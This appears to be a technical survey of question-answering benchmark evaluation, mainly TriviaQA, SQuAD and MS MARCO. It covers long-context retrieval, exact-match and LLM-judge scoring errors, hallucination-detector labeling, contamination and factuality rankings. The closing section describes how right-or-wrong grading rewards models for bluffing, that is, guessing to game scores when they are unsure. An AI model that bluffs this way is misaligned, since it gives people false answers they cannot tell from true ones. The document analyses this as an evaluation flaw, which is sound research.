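A long context window lets developers give the language model many chunks, or the whole document, and rely on it to pick out the relevant part. This works only if the model can find that part. *Lost in the Middle*, a 2023 paper by Liu and colleagues, found that models used information better when it was at the beginning or end of their input than when it was in the middle.

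Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Context LLMs Meet RAG*, tried to exploit this by reordering the retrieved passages to put the best matches at the two ends and the weakest in the middle. Five passages ranked 1 to 5, for example, appear in the order 1, 3, 5, 4, 2. Reordering made almost no difference with a few passages but helped consistently with many.

They also varied the number of passages for questions from Natural Questions. With a strong retriever, accuracy first rose as they added passages and then fell or leveled off. With BM25, it mostly kept rising or fell only slightly. To find out why, Jin and colleagues gave models one passage with the answer and a growing number without it. Passages without the answer did more harm when the strong retriever had ranked them highly than when they came from BM25 or were random, probably because they looked more like answers. Gemini 1.5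 Pro handled random passages well but was misled by the retrieved ones. Tests that pad the input with random text can therefore make a model look more reliable than it would be in a RAG system.

*HELMET* (Yen, Gao and colleagues, 2024) used this harder kind of padding and included TriviaQA. The researchers gave each model a 100-word Wikipedia passage containing the answer, placed it at one of six positions, and filled the rest of the input with retrieved passages that did not contain the answer. The scores below are averages over TriviaQA and three other datasets. An answer counts as correct if it contains a reference answer.

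| Model | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 73.9 | 72.4 | 70.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 73.6 | 72.3 | 71.1 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 74.0 | 70.9 | 56.2 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 70.8 | 66.5 | 59.5 |
| Mistral Nemo | 67.8 | 57.3 | 40.0 |

The two strongest models lost less than four points when the input became 16 times as long. The others, including a Llama model that had matched the top two at 8,000 tokens, lost much more. A model's score on short inputs is therefore a poor predictor of its score on long ones.

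Scores fell much more steeply in the same study on MS MARCO, which has the shortest texts of the three benchmarks. Yen and colleagues gave models a query with many MS MARCO passages and asked for the ten most relevant in order. As the input grew from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, GPT-4o's NDCG@10, on a scale of 0 to 100, fell from 86.9 to 50.0, and the smaller Llama model's fell from 67.0 to 14.0. Longer inputs also contained more passages to rank, so length alone didn't cause the drop. The result shows that how well a model handles a long input depends heavily on the task, since finding one fact is much easier than comparing hundreds of passages.

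In their 2025 study, which also tested masked tokens, Du and colleagues kept the evidence fixed and added blank space to separate the effect of length from that of distraction. With 30,000 blank tokens between the evidence and the question, GPT-4o's score fell by 1.0 point on multiple-choice exam questions and 7.0 points on school mathematics. Gemini's score fell by 3.9 points on the exam questions but rose by 6.2 on the mathematics.

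Claude 3.5 lost 67.6 points on the exam questions but only 6.0 on the mathematics, so the larger loss looks more like a problem with that test than a general effect of length. Accuracy still dropped when the evidence came immediately before the question, so the position of the evidence cannot fully explain the drop. None of these tasks closely resembles answering trivia questions, and the effect varies too much between models and tasks to predict a TriviaQA score.

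### Retrieved chunks compared with whole texts

*LongBench* (Bai, Lv and colleagues, 2023) compared the two approaches on eight question-answering datasets in English and Chinese. The model received either the whole text, with the middle removed if it was too long, or only its best-matching chunks. The best retrieval setting, by the average of F1 and ROUGE-L scores, used seven chunks of 200 words each.

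| Model | Context window in tokens | Whole text | Seven chunks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16,000 | 40.7 | 39.9 |
| ChatGLM2, 6 billion parameters | 32,000 | 36.1 | 34.4 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 4,000 | 19.9 | 24.0 |

Retrieval helped the model whose context window was too small to hold a long text. The other two models did slightly better on average with the whole text, but retrieved chunks scored nearly as well with far fewer words. Results also varied by dataset. With retrieval, GPT-3.5 gained 3.5 points on MuSiQue, whose questions require linking up to four facts, and lost 5.2 on questions about research papers.

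TriviaQA was not part of this comparison. The benchmark uses it in a separate test, which puts between 2 and 24 solved examples before the real question. A high score on this test is weak evidence that a model can read one long document. GPT-3.5 scored 91.4 F1, but Llama 2 scored 77.8 even though its window could hold less than half of an average input. When an input was too long, Bai and colleagues kept the beginning and the end, so the real question and its passage probably survived. They also built the examples from passages of under 1,000 words.

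A system can also start from chunks and then look at more of the document they came from. Xu, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Equipping Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models with Document Structure Awareness*, trained a language model to do this using an outline of each article. The model receives the headings and the text around the retrieved chunks, and can keep a passage, open another section, or stop. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions, this raised EM from 40.9 with ordinary retrieval to 45.3. Without the outline, when the model could only accept or reject retrieved passages, the score was 41.3, so most of the gain came from being able to look elsewhere in the article. The paper also reports improvements on TriviaQA.

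### Answering without reading

If a model learned the answer in training, it can answer without the document, so its score may hardly change with document length. Bai's team checked for this by testing three models with and without the texts. On HotpotQA, whose texts come from Wikipedia, GPT-3.5 scored 31.7 F1 without the texts and 51.6 with them, while Llama 2 scored about the same either way (25.5 without, 25.4 with). On NarrativeQA, which asks about stories, GPT-3.5 scored 4.7 without the text and 23.6 with it.

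They did not run this check on TriviaQA, but the problem is probably worse there, since GPT-4 could answer about 90% of Wang's sample from memory in 2023. Across five datasets, including TriviaQA, Xu and colleagues found that the larger the model, the less ordinary retrieval added to what it could answer from memory. When a strong model is given a long document and scores well on TriviaQA, the score is therefore weak evidence that it found the answers in the document.

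Newer tests try to avoid this problem. In *LongBench v2* (2024), most models answered 25–30% of the questions correctly without the text, about the same as guessing. They did somewhat better on two of the six task types, perhaps because their training data included some of the novels, documents or code.

### How much difficulty remains for 2026 models

The experiments on adding text mostly used models from 2024 or earlier, so we can only estimate the effect on 2026 models. An average TriviaQA document is shorter than the shortest input that Yen and colleagues tested, and the best models of 2024 lost little accuracy even at 128,000 tokens. Unless newer models have become worse at handling long inputs, the length of an average TriviaQA document should have little effect on their scores.

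Splitting documents into good chunks is still worth the effort for small models, which many RAG systems use because they are cheaper. Mistral Nemo, for example, had already lost ten points at 32,000 tokens.

Some difficulties have little to do with the length of a single document. A larger context window can't supply evidence that TriviaQA's documents lack. In a RAG system, the retriever also has to find the right text among many similar passages. Results from Jin's team suggest that the most similar passages do the most harm.

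A few TriviaQA inputs are still too long for current models. When researchers join all the documents for a question, as in *LongT5*, the longest input exceeds even Gemini 3.5 Flash's million-token window.

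## When correct answers are marked wrong

Exact match and token F1 suited the systems of 2016 and 2017, which answered by copying a few words from a text. Language models usually answer in their own sentences, and string comparison can mark these wrong even when they are correct. The share of correct answers marked wrong varies with how each model phrases them, so the metrics can rank models in the wrong order as well as score them too low.

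### Four ways exact match fails

The following examples all come from Natural Questions. The first, from *What's in a Name?* (Si, Zhao and Boyd-Graber, 2021), involves a missing alias. A system named Apple's chief executive as "Tim Cook" and scored zero because the only reference answer was "Timothy Donald Cook".

*Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues, 2023) gives examples of the other three. An answer can be more specific than the reference. Both "1960" and "July 4, 1960" correctly say when the US flag gained its 50th star, but the full date is marked wrong if the reference list contains only the year. An answer can also be a full sentence, such as "Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1995" when the reference is "1995". Finally, the reference itself can be wrong. For the largest ethnic group in Mexico, the dataset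 gives "K'iche", a Maya people who live mainly in Guatemala, so the correct answer, "Mestizos", is marked wrong and "K'iche" is marked right.

Kamalloo's team found 493 correct answers that failed exact match. About half meant the same as the reference answer but used different words. Another 20.6% answered questions with many possible answers, such as one asking for an example of a government monopoly, and 15.0% were more or less specific than the reference. The remaining 14% or so involved ambiguous questions or wrong references, which a better matching program can't fix.

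TriviaQA and SQuAD have faulty questions too. About 16% of TriviaQA questions are ambiguous, according to *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026). *ECUASₙ* (2026) presents a hand-cleaned set of 455 TriviaQA questions, which leaves out some whose answers had changed, such as who was the last British man to reach a Grand Slam singles final. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) reports problems with up to 30% of examples in three reading comprehension datasets, including SQuAD 2.0. One SQuAD 2.0 question asks, "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?" A worker had made an answerable question unanswerable by changing "is" to "isn't".

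Bad questions also mean that a test needs more questions to tell two systems apart. *What Question Answering can Learn from Trivia Nerds* (2019) estimates that it needs 2,500 if every question helps to do this, and 15,000 if three quarters are too easy, too hard or wrongly annotated.

### What aliases add

Si and colleagues tested the simplest fix, accepting other names for the reference answer. For Natural Questions and SQuAD, they looked up each reference answer in Freebase, a large database of facts, and added the aliases listed there. For TriviaQA, they used the Wikipedia aliases that come with the dataset. The same type of system answered all the questions by searching Wikipedia.

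| Dataset | Average accepted answers, before and after | EM, original answers | EM, with aliases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 1.7 and 13.0 | 34.9 | 36.4 |
| TriviaQA | 1.0 and 14.0 | 49.9 | 54.7 |
| SQuAD | 1.0 and 5.6 | 18.9 | 19.6 |

TriviaQA gained the most because nearly all of its answers are names. Its official scoring program already counts the aliases, so the 4.8-point gain is only what a tester would lose by ignoring them. SQuAD gained little, partly because only 32% of its answers matched a Freebase entry.

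The researchers checked 50 newly accepted answers from each dataset and judged at least 47 of each 50 correct. The aliases worked less well as training data for SQuAD, where 16 of 50 new training examples were wrong. Training with aliases slightly lowered the score on SQuAD and raised the scores on the other two datasets.

Listing aliases doesn't help when a model answers in a full sentence. "The chief executive is Tim Cook" fails exact match even if "Tim Cook" is on the list of accepted answers.

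### Marking the answers by hand

To find out how much exact match misses, Kamalloo and colleagues ran 12 systems on 301 questions from Natural Questions and marked all 1,490 distinct answers themselves. Two of them judged each answer without knowing which system had produced it, or whether it was a reference answer, and could search the web for evidence. A third settled the 202 disagreements. These are six of the systems:

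| System | EM | Correct according to people |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, no examples in the prompt | 12.6 | 71.4 |
| InstructGPT, 64 examples in the prompt | 33.9 | 75.8 |
| DPR with a reader | 45.9 | 58.8 |
| FiD | 47.8 | 64.8 |
| R2-D2 | 52.8 | 71.4 |
| EMDR² | 53.2 | 73.1 |

InstructGPT, an early OpenAI language model, answered from memory here, while the other systems searched Wikipedia and had learned from the training data to give short answers. The two InstructGPT versions ranked last by exact match. When people judged the answers, the version with examples ranked first and the other tied for fourth. The top version led EMDR² by about eight questions, so its first place is uncertain, but it clearly rose from the bottom.

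The two InstructGPT rows come from the same model, with and without examples in the prompt. Their scores differ by 21.3 points under exact match but by only 4.4 points when people judge the answers. The examples evidently taught the model mostly how to format an answer.

These figures apply to Natural Questions only. In 2023, Wang and colleagues compared string matching with human marking of answers from FiD and four language models on Natural Questions and TriviaQA. FiD's answers had to match a reference answer exactly, while the language models' responses only had to contain one. On TriviaQA, all five scores were 7 to 8 points lower with string matching than with human marking, but the ranking was the same. On Natural Questions, they were 10 to 17 points lower, and FiD ranked above ChatGPT-3.5, which people had rated higher. TriviaQA's long alias lists probably explain part of the difference.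 The paper's other set of human scores for TriviaQA gives the same ranking but smaller losses, from zero to 4.7 points.

### Language models as judges

Marking by hand is slow, so many researchers now use a language model as the judge (an "LLM judge"), as Veturi's team did. Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, tested this on TriviaQA. Nine models answered the same 400 questions, and people marked the answers. The researchers then compared the human marks with those from 11 language models and two string rules, exact match and "contains a reference answer". The table gives the percentage marked correct for five of the nine models:

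| Model answering | Exact match | Contains a reference | GPT-4 Turbo as judge | Llama 3 70B as judge | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 58.25 | 70.00 | 90.00 | 92.75 | 91.50 |
| Llama 2 70B, base | 63.75 | 68.00 | 82.50 | 86.50 | 83.75 |
| Llama 2 70B, chat | 36.25 | 59.50 | 73.00 | 75.75 | 72.25 |
| Mistral 7B, chat | 20.25 | 44.00 | 56.50 | 62.50 | 60.75 |
| Llama 2 13B, chat | 0.25 | 46.25 | 59.00 | 64.00 | 56.50 |

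Base models continue the pattern of the examples in their prompt, while chat models have had further training in conversation. This gives base models an advantage under exact match, which ranks Llama 2 70B base above GPT-4 Turbo even though people scored the Llama model almost eight points lower. Llama 2 13B chat got credit for only one answer in 400, although more than half of its answers were right. The paper says its exact match ignored capitalization but doesn't mention punctuation, so a final period may have been enough to fail an answer.

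The best judges agreed with people much more closely, though not as closely as people agreed with each other. The researchers measured agreement with Scott's pi, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Individual people scored 0.96 against the majority of three, Llama 3 70B scored 0.88 and GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.87. A judge can have a high percentage of agreement with people and still give inaccurate scores. Llama 3 8B agreed with people on more than 80% of answers, but it gave Llama 2 13B chat a score of 82.75, which is 26 points too high.

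Thakur and colleagues conclude that judges tend to be lenient when in doubt. Their scores support this for Llama 3 70B, which gave all nine models higher scores than human graders did. The largest difference was 7.5 points, although the paper's text gives a maximum of 5 for the best judges. GPT-4 Turbo was slightly strict overall and gave seven of the nine lower scores. GPT-4 Turbo caught 34% of incomplete answers and Llama 3 70B caught 23%, while both caught over 96% of answers that named the wrong person or thing. For example, on a question about the five Tudor monarchs other than Lady Jane Grey, "Henry VII, Henry VIII, Edward, Mary, and Elizabeth" should be marked wrong as incomplete because it leaves out the numbers of the last three.

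Automatic grading matched the human rankings more closely than the human scores. GPT-4 Turbo's order of the nine models differed from the human order by two swaps between neighbors. The "contains" rule, which costs almost nothing to run, differed by one swap, even though its scores were 10 to 22 points too low. It was strict with every model, so it distorted the ranking less than exact match, which was much stricter with chat models.

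When Kamalloo's team used InstructGPT to judge the Natural Questions answers, it also reversed the human ranking, scoring the version without examples at 77.1 and the version with examples at 67.8. The version without examples wrote longer answers, and 47 of its wrong answers contained unsupported claims. InstructGPT accepted 30 of those 47, while GPT-4 accepted nine.

### Newer judges

More recent studies confirm that judges beat string matching on short answers, but their findings differ on the direction of the remaining errors. *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (2025) tested three judges on datasets whose answers are spans of text, as in SQuAD. The lowest correlation between a judge's verdicts and people's was 0.653, while F1 reached 0.451 at its most lenient threshold. In *DocScope* (2026), a benchmark on long documents, every judge agreed with people on more than 96% of 150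 answers, about as well as the human annotators agreed with each other.

The results are worse for longer answers in specialized fields. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared a judge with people on legal questions. The judge wrongly rejected 10.8% of all answers and wrongly accepted 0.9%, so a system that people scored at 72.0% got 62.1%. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), which studied a chatbot that explains policies to students, found that the judge was too lenient. GPT-5.4 gave the chatbot's answers an average of 1.44 out of 2 for correctness, compared with 1.24 from people, and its agreement with people on individual answers was only slightly better than chance. Neither study used trivia questions, but they show that a judge that is reliable on TriviaQA may not be reliable elsewhere.

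Some of the disagreement comes from what the judge is told to check. Suppose a model answers that Lee Krasner married "Jackson Pollock, who was born in Wyoming". The birthplace is right, but the reference answer contains only the name. A judge told to reject anything the reference does not support will mark this answer as false. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 900 hand-marked answers, a third of them to TriviaQA questions, and seven judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. For most combinations of judge and answering model, the judge agreed more closely with people when it was asked about factual errors than when it was asked about support from the reference. Using a stronger judge did not reliably remove the problem.

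Human marks also depend on the annotators' instructions. Valjakka's and Thakur's annotators had to mark a correct answer wrong if it came with a false detail, while Wang's looked only at the direct answer and ignored any explanation. A wordy model would score better under Wang's rules, so even two human scores on TriviaQA may not be comparable.

### How a small error reverses a two-point gap

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives a formula for the effect of marking errors on a score:

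measured score = true score × share of correct answers accepted + (1 − true score) × share of wrong answers accepted

Suppose model A answers 80% of the questions correctly and model B answers 78%. The scorer never accepts a wrong answer. It accepts all of B's correct answers, which are short, but rejects 5% of A's because A writes in sentences:

A's measured score = 0.80 × 0.95 = 76%

B's measured score = 0.78 × 1.00 = 78%

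A now trails B by two points instead of leading by two. If the scorer had rejected 5% of both models' correct answers, A would still lead, 76.0% to 74.1%. In this example, B overtakes A once the scorer rejects more than 2.5% of A's correct answers and none of B's.

A tester can correct for such errors by having people mark a sample of the answers, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends. The sample gives an estimate of the two acceptance rates, and solving the formula for the true score gives:

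true score = (measured score − share of wrong answers accepted) / (share of correct answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted)

A's corrected score is 0.76 / 0.95, or 80%. But the sample has to include answers from each model. If the tester used the average acceptance rate of 97.5% for both, A would score 77.9% and B 80.0%, and the order would still be wrong.

Fiedler found such a reversal in real data. On mathematics questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, the true accuracies of two small models differed by 0.3 points. Mistral Large's raw judgments put the less accurate model 4.6 points ahead.

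### Effects on research into detecting false answers

Scoring errors also affect research on hallucination detectors, which estimate whether a model's answer is false without seeing the reference answer. To test a detector, researchers typically have a model answer questions from a dataset such as TriviaQA or SQuAD, label each answer true or false with an automatic rule, and check whether the detector's warnings match the labels. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen false answer a higher warning score than a randomly chosen true one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

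A common rule labels an answer false if its ROUGE-L score is below 0.3. *The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak et al., 2025) shows how this rule can label a correct answer false. Asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, a model answered "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813", and the reference answer was "1813". Only one of the answer's 12 words matches, so its precision is 1/12, its recall is 1 and its ROUGE-L is about 0.15. For a one-word reference, a correct answer of *n* words scores 2 / (*n* + 1), so any answer of six or more words is labeled false.

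The labels therefore partly reflect answer length. Some detectors also give longer answers higher warning scores, so they will seem to work whether or not they can recognize false answers. Janiak's team measured the correlation between several detectors' scores and answer length. For Eigenscore, which compares a model's internal states across several answers to the same question, it was 0.83 with one model and 0.89 with another.

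The researchers then tested the detectors separately with ROUGE-L labels and with labels from GPT-4o mini. The table shows AUROC on TriviaQA for answers from two small models given no examples in the prompt. Perplexity measures how unlikely the answer's words were under the model's own probabilities, semantic entropy measures how much the meaning varies across repeated answers, and eRank measures how varied the model's internal states are.

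| Detector | Mistral 7B, ROUGE-L | Mistral 7B, judge | Llama 3.1 8B, ROUGE-L | Llama 3.1 8B, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.843 | 0.627 | 0.733 | 0.789 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.726 | 0.707 | 0.769 | 0.832 |
| Eigenscore | 0.775 | 0.652 | 0.752 | 0.734 |
| eRank | 0.851 | 0.645 | 0.717 | 0.660 |
| Answer length alone | 0.929 | 0.673 | 0.760 | 0.691 |

With ROUGE-L labels, counting the words in Mistral's answers worked better than any of the actual detectors. With the judge's labels, semantic entropy was best for Mistral, though it had ranked last of the five with ROUGE-L labels. On SQuAD questions asked without their paragraphs, Eigenscore's result for Mistral fell from 0.803 with ROUGE-L labels to 0.648 with the judge's. For Llama, perplexity and semantic entropy scored higher with the judge's labels, so ROUGE-L did not inflate every result.

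The effect was larger for Mistral because ROUGE-L was less suited to its answers. On TriviaQA, ROUGE-L marked only 29.0% of them correct, while the judge marked 64.8% correct. Adding five examples to the prompt raised the ROUGE-L figure to 53.8% but the judge's to only 69.7%.

The paper's headline drop of 45.9% is for perplexity on Natural Questions, where AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.584. That is a fall of 31% from the original value, and the researchers got the larger figure by dividing by 0.584 instead of 0.852. Their human check also makes ROUGE-L look worse than it is in general, because they chose 200 answers on which ROUGE-L and the judge tended to disagree. Mistral's false answers were longer on average, so length still has some value as a signal and scores 0.673 under the judge.

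Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) prove in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* that detector rankings become distorted whenever the detector and the labels share a bias. Of the seven labeling methods they tested, LLM judges were the least affected by length.

Labeling practice has only partly changed since then. *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty* (2025) still uses ROUGE-L on TriviaQA, with a stricter threshold of 0.5, which marks any correct answer of four or more words wrong when the reference is one word. *DRIFT* (2026) rejects string matching as unreliable and uses GPT-4o as a judge instead. *Grad Detect* (2026) also uses a judge and reports a manual check of 500 labels. *When Answers Stray from Questions* (2026) uses a judge for TriviaQA but a token F1 threshold for SQuAD, so its results on the two datasets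 use different definitions of a false answer.

*Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities* (2026) counts a TriviaQA answer as true if it contains any accepted alias. This avoids the penalty for long answers, but the paper acknowledges that a short alias can match part of an unrelated word. For some models, the program also searched text generated after the answer ended, so a model could get credit for a name that was not in its answer.

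## Ranking language models by factuality

Developers often list TriviaQA scores in reports on new models as a measure of factual knowledge. In most of these tests the model gets the question without any documents, so the score is the share of trivia answers it can recall from training. Recalling facts is only one part of factuality, and the best models' TriviaQA scores are now very similar.

### How TriviaQA became a test of memory

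In 2020, Roberts and colleagues used TriviaQA to estimate how much knowledge Google's T5 language model had stored. They trained T5 further on TriviaQA's questions and answers, then gave it new questions. The exact match (EM) score on the official Wikipedia test set rose with model size, from 29.1 with 220 million parameters to 50.1 with 11 billion.

Extra pretraining, in which the model filled in names and dates that a program had hidden in Wikipedia sentences, raised the largest version's score to 60.5. This task is close to answering a trivia question. The same model scored only 51.0 on the development questions that open-domain papers use, so the choice of question set can matter as much as the extra training.

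T5 was trained on TriviaQA, so repeated questions probably helped it, as they helped the systems that Lewis and colleagues examined. For GPT-3, also from 2020, OpenAI put up to 64 solved examples in the prompt instead of training the model specifically on the dataset. Later developers mostly did the same with fewer examples. The table gives EM as the developers reported it, and the last three rows come from *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

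| Model | Year | Solved examples in the prompt | EM |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5, 11 billion parameters, extra pretraining | 2020 | none, but trained on TriviaQA | 60.5 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 2020 | 0 | 64.3 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 2020 | 1 | 68.0 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 2020 | 64 | 71.2 |
| PaLM, 540 billion | 2022 | 1 | 81.4 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 2023 | 1 | 85.0 |
| PaLM 2, largest version | 2023 | 1 | 86.1 |
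| DeepSeek-V3.2, base model | 2025 | 5 | 83.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, base model | 2026 | 5 | 82.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, base model | 2026 | 5 | 85.6 |

With one example in the prompt, the best score in the table rose by 13 points from 2020 to 2022 and about five more by 2023. Three years later, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters scored about the same as PaLM 2, even though it was given five examples.

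The level of this plateau depends on the test set-up. In 2024, Meta reported 91.8 for its largest Llama 3.1 model on TriviaQA's Wikipedia questions, while DeepSeek measured 82.7 for the same model. Reported scores also differ for small models. *System X* (2026) tested Qwen3-0.6B on 300 TriviaQA questions with five examples in the prompt and got 12.0%, while an earlier paper with the same sample size had reported 4.0%. The two papers agreed to within two points on three other benchmarks, and *System X* could not explain the difference on TriviaQA. Scores from different reports are therefore a poor basis for ranking models.

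### What SQuAD and MS MARCO test instead

SQuAD and MS MARCO normally give the model text to answer from, so it can do well without knowing anything about the subject. *Can Generative Pre-trained Language Models Serve as Knowledge Bases for Closed-book QA?* (2021) tested BART on SQuAD questions without their paragraphs and found that it had trouble both remembering the details and using what it remembered to answer. But some SQuAD questions make little sense without their paragraph, so they are a poor test of memory.

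Both datasets are better suited to testing faithfulness when the model is given the text. RAGTruth, a collection of nearly 18,000 model responses published in 2024, uses MS MARCO for this purpose. Six language models answered selected questions about daily life, using three of the retrieved passages for each question. Annotators then marked every span that contradicted the passages or had no support in them.

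Those marks don't measure factuality. Suppose a model correctly answers the question about student aid in Ontario from the passages but adds an application deadline that they don't mention. RAGTruth counts the deadline as a hallucination even if it is right.

Faithfulness and factuality can also conflict in practice. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested models on questions whose answers change over time, including some from BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions with passages. Without the passages, Qwen2.5-7B agreed with current facts 2.7 percentage points more often than with BoolQ's answers. With the passages, it agreed with BoolQ's answers 12.2 points more often than with current facts. The passages apparently led the model to give outdated answers.

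### How much the top scores can differ

One way to judge a gap between two TriviaQA scores is to estimate how much each score could vary by chance. For a model that gets 85% of 11,313 questions right, the usual 95% interval extends this far on either side:

1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15 / 11,313) = 0.0066

The interval is therefore about 84.3% to 85.7%. The margin for the gap between two such models is about 0.9 points if we treat their results as independent. Because both models answer the same questions, a question-by-question comparison can be more precise. If one model is right and the other wrong on 10% of the questions, the margin falls to about 0.6 points.

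A two-point gap on the full set is unlikely to be due to chance. Ambiguous questions and marking errors are a bigger worry, since adding more questions of the same kind doesn't remove them. They also partly explain why a model scores 85% rather than 100%, so not every lost point reflects missing knowledge.

DeepSeek's results show how little room is left. The company tested three of its base models with the same settings on TriviaQA and two newer tests, SimpleQA Verified and FACTS Parametric, which also ask for short answers from memory:

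| Base model | TriviaQA | SimpleQA Verified | FACTS Parametric |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 83.3 | 28.3 | 27.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82.8 | 30.1 | 33.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 85.6 | 55.2 | 62.6 |

V4-Pro leads V3.2 by 2.3 points on TriviaQA and by 27 and 35 points on the other two benchmarks. TriviaQA leaves less room for improvement above 83, but that explains only part of the difference, because V4-Pro made 14% fewer errors than V3.2 on TriviaQA and 38% fewer on SimpleQA Verified. If most of the remaining TriviaQA errors came from gaps in knowledge, we would expect V4-Pro, which knows much more, to fix more of them.

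The order of the other two models also changes. V3.2 leads V4-Flash by half a point on TriviaQA but trails it by 1.8 points on SimpleQA Verified and 6.8 on FACTS Parametric. Only the 6.8-point gap is clearly larger than chance would produce.

### Test questions in the training data

A closed-book test requires the facts to be in the training data, since the model has no other source for them. Contamination is a problem when the training data also contains the test's questions and answers, because a model can then repeat an answer it could not produce if the question were worded differently.

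OpenAI searched for overlaps between GPT-3's training text and its test sets, and flagged more than 90% of the SQuAD 2.0 examples. In every overlap the researchers inspected by hand, the training text contained the source paragraph but not the question and its answer. Training on the paragraph would make little difference to a test of reading, though it could give the model useful background.

TriviaQA's answers are at greater risk of appearing in a model's training data because its questions come from public quiz websites that also give the answers, and the dataset has been online since 2017. Roberts and colleagues urged others to submit answers to the official test set, whose reference answers are private, instead of relying on the public development set. This prevents developers from tuning a system to the public answers, but the original quiz pages may still be in the model's training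 data.

Even so, a model doesn't always remember what it was trained on. Without the paragraphs, nanochat failed most of the SQuAD questions whose answers were in its training text. Larger models remember more, so they may answer more of these questions from memory.

Private questions are a better check. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis keeps part of its knowledge test, AA-Omniscience, private. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports that, across the results of 86 models in October 2026, scores on the public and private questions had a correlation of 0.991 and an average difference of only 0.2 points. Publishing some of the questions had apparently not inflated scores much by then, though the average could hide a problem with an individual model. The research group Epoch AI suspects that Qwen3-Max-Instruct's result on SimpleQA Verified, whose questions are public, is contaminated.

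### Well-known subjects

Quiz writers tend to ask about things people have heard of, so TriviaQA has relatively few questions about obscure subjects. In 2023, Mallen and colleagues built PopQA to measure how much a subject's popularity affects language models' accuracy. They generated 14,267 questions from a database of facts and used Wikipedia page views to measure popularity. Models were more accurate on popular subjects, and larger models outperformed smaller ones mostly on those subjects.

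*Beyond Math and Code* (2026) tested six small models on TriviaQA, PopQA and OpenAI's SimpleQA, a set of deliberately difficult questions, under one protocol. These are their scores before the paper's own training method:

| Model | TriviaQA | PopQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 74.7% | 32.0% | 5.7% |
| OLMo 2, 13 billion | 68.6% | 26.5% | 2.2% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 65.8% | 18.9% | 2.0% |
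| Qwen3, 8 billion | 63.8% | 21.5% | 3.0% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 57.8% | 18.5% | 2.2% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 52.3% | 17.7% | 3.0% |

The models score less than half as high on PopQA as on TriviaQA, so TriviaQA overstates their factual knowledge. But both benchmarks rank the models in nearly the same order, with only one adjacent pair switching places.

The order changes more on SimpleQA. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen model comes last on TriviaQA but beats the 14-billion one by about a point on SimpleQA, a little more than we would expect by chance with 4,326 questions. But both models score only 2–3%, so a few lucky guesses or differences in how readily they answer could account for the gap.

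The paper tested each model on 40,964 questions, which implies that it used the joined version of TriviaQA, where most questions appear twice. The scores are therefore somewhat less precise than 40,964 distinct questions would give.

### Answers that have gone out of date

Trivia answers can change, for example when someone breaks a record. Jiang and colleagues used a language model to find time-sensitive questions in five datasets, then looked up the current answers on the web in July 2025. They report that 37.05% of TriviaQA's time-sensitive questions had outdated answers.

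Only 2.22% of the 11,313 TriviaQA questions, or about 251, are time-sensitive. About 93 of these were outdated, which is 0.8% of the whole set. The same calculation for their copy of Natural Questions gives 2.5%. The TriviaQA count is approximate because annotators found that the web search gave an accurate answer only about 90% of the time.

The effect on scores is smaller still because a model loses a point only if it gives the current answer. GPT-4o mini did so on about 50 of the outdated questions, and the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on about 23. Updating the answers would raise GPT-4o mini's score by about 0.4 points and Llama's by about 0.2, not counting points they would lose for giving outdated answers. Stale answers matter when top models have close scores, but they are a much smaller problem than ambiguous questions.

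### Wrong guesses and "I don't know"

Because TriviaQA gives no credit for abstaining, guessing never lowers a model's score. Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly. On the other 20, one guesses and gets five right, for a score of 85, while the other abstains and scores 80. The first ranks higher even though it gave 15 false answers and the second gave none.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) checks whether ten influential evaluations use this kind of right-or-wrong grading, which it argues rewards bluffing. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) agree and add that such grading reinforces overconfidence when developers train models to do well on these tests.

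A tester can discourage guessing by subtracting points for wrong answers. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs *p* points and abstaining earns 0, then guessing pays only when the model's chance of being right is above:

*p* / (1 + *p*)

If wrong answers carry no penalty, guessing raises the expected score whenever there is any chance of being right. With a penalty of 1, guessing helps only when that chance is above 50%, and with a penalty of 3, only when it is above 75%. In the example, a penalty of 1 reduces the guessing model's score to 85 − 15 = 70, while the cautious one still scores 80.

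Whether a test should do this depends on its purpose. To find out what models know, it makes sense to have them all guess, because a model that declines to answer may still know the answer. A tester who wants to find out how far people can trust a model's answers has to count false answers separately.

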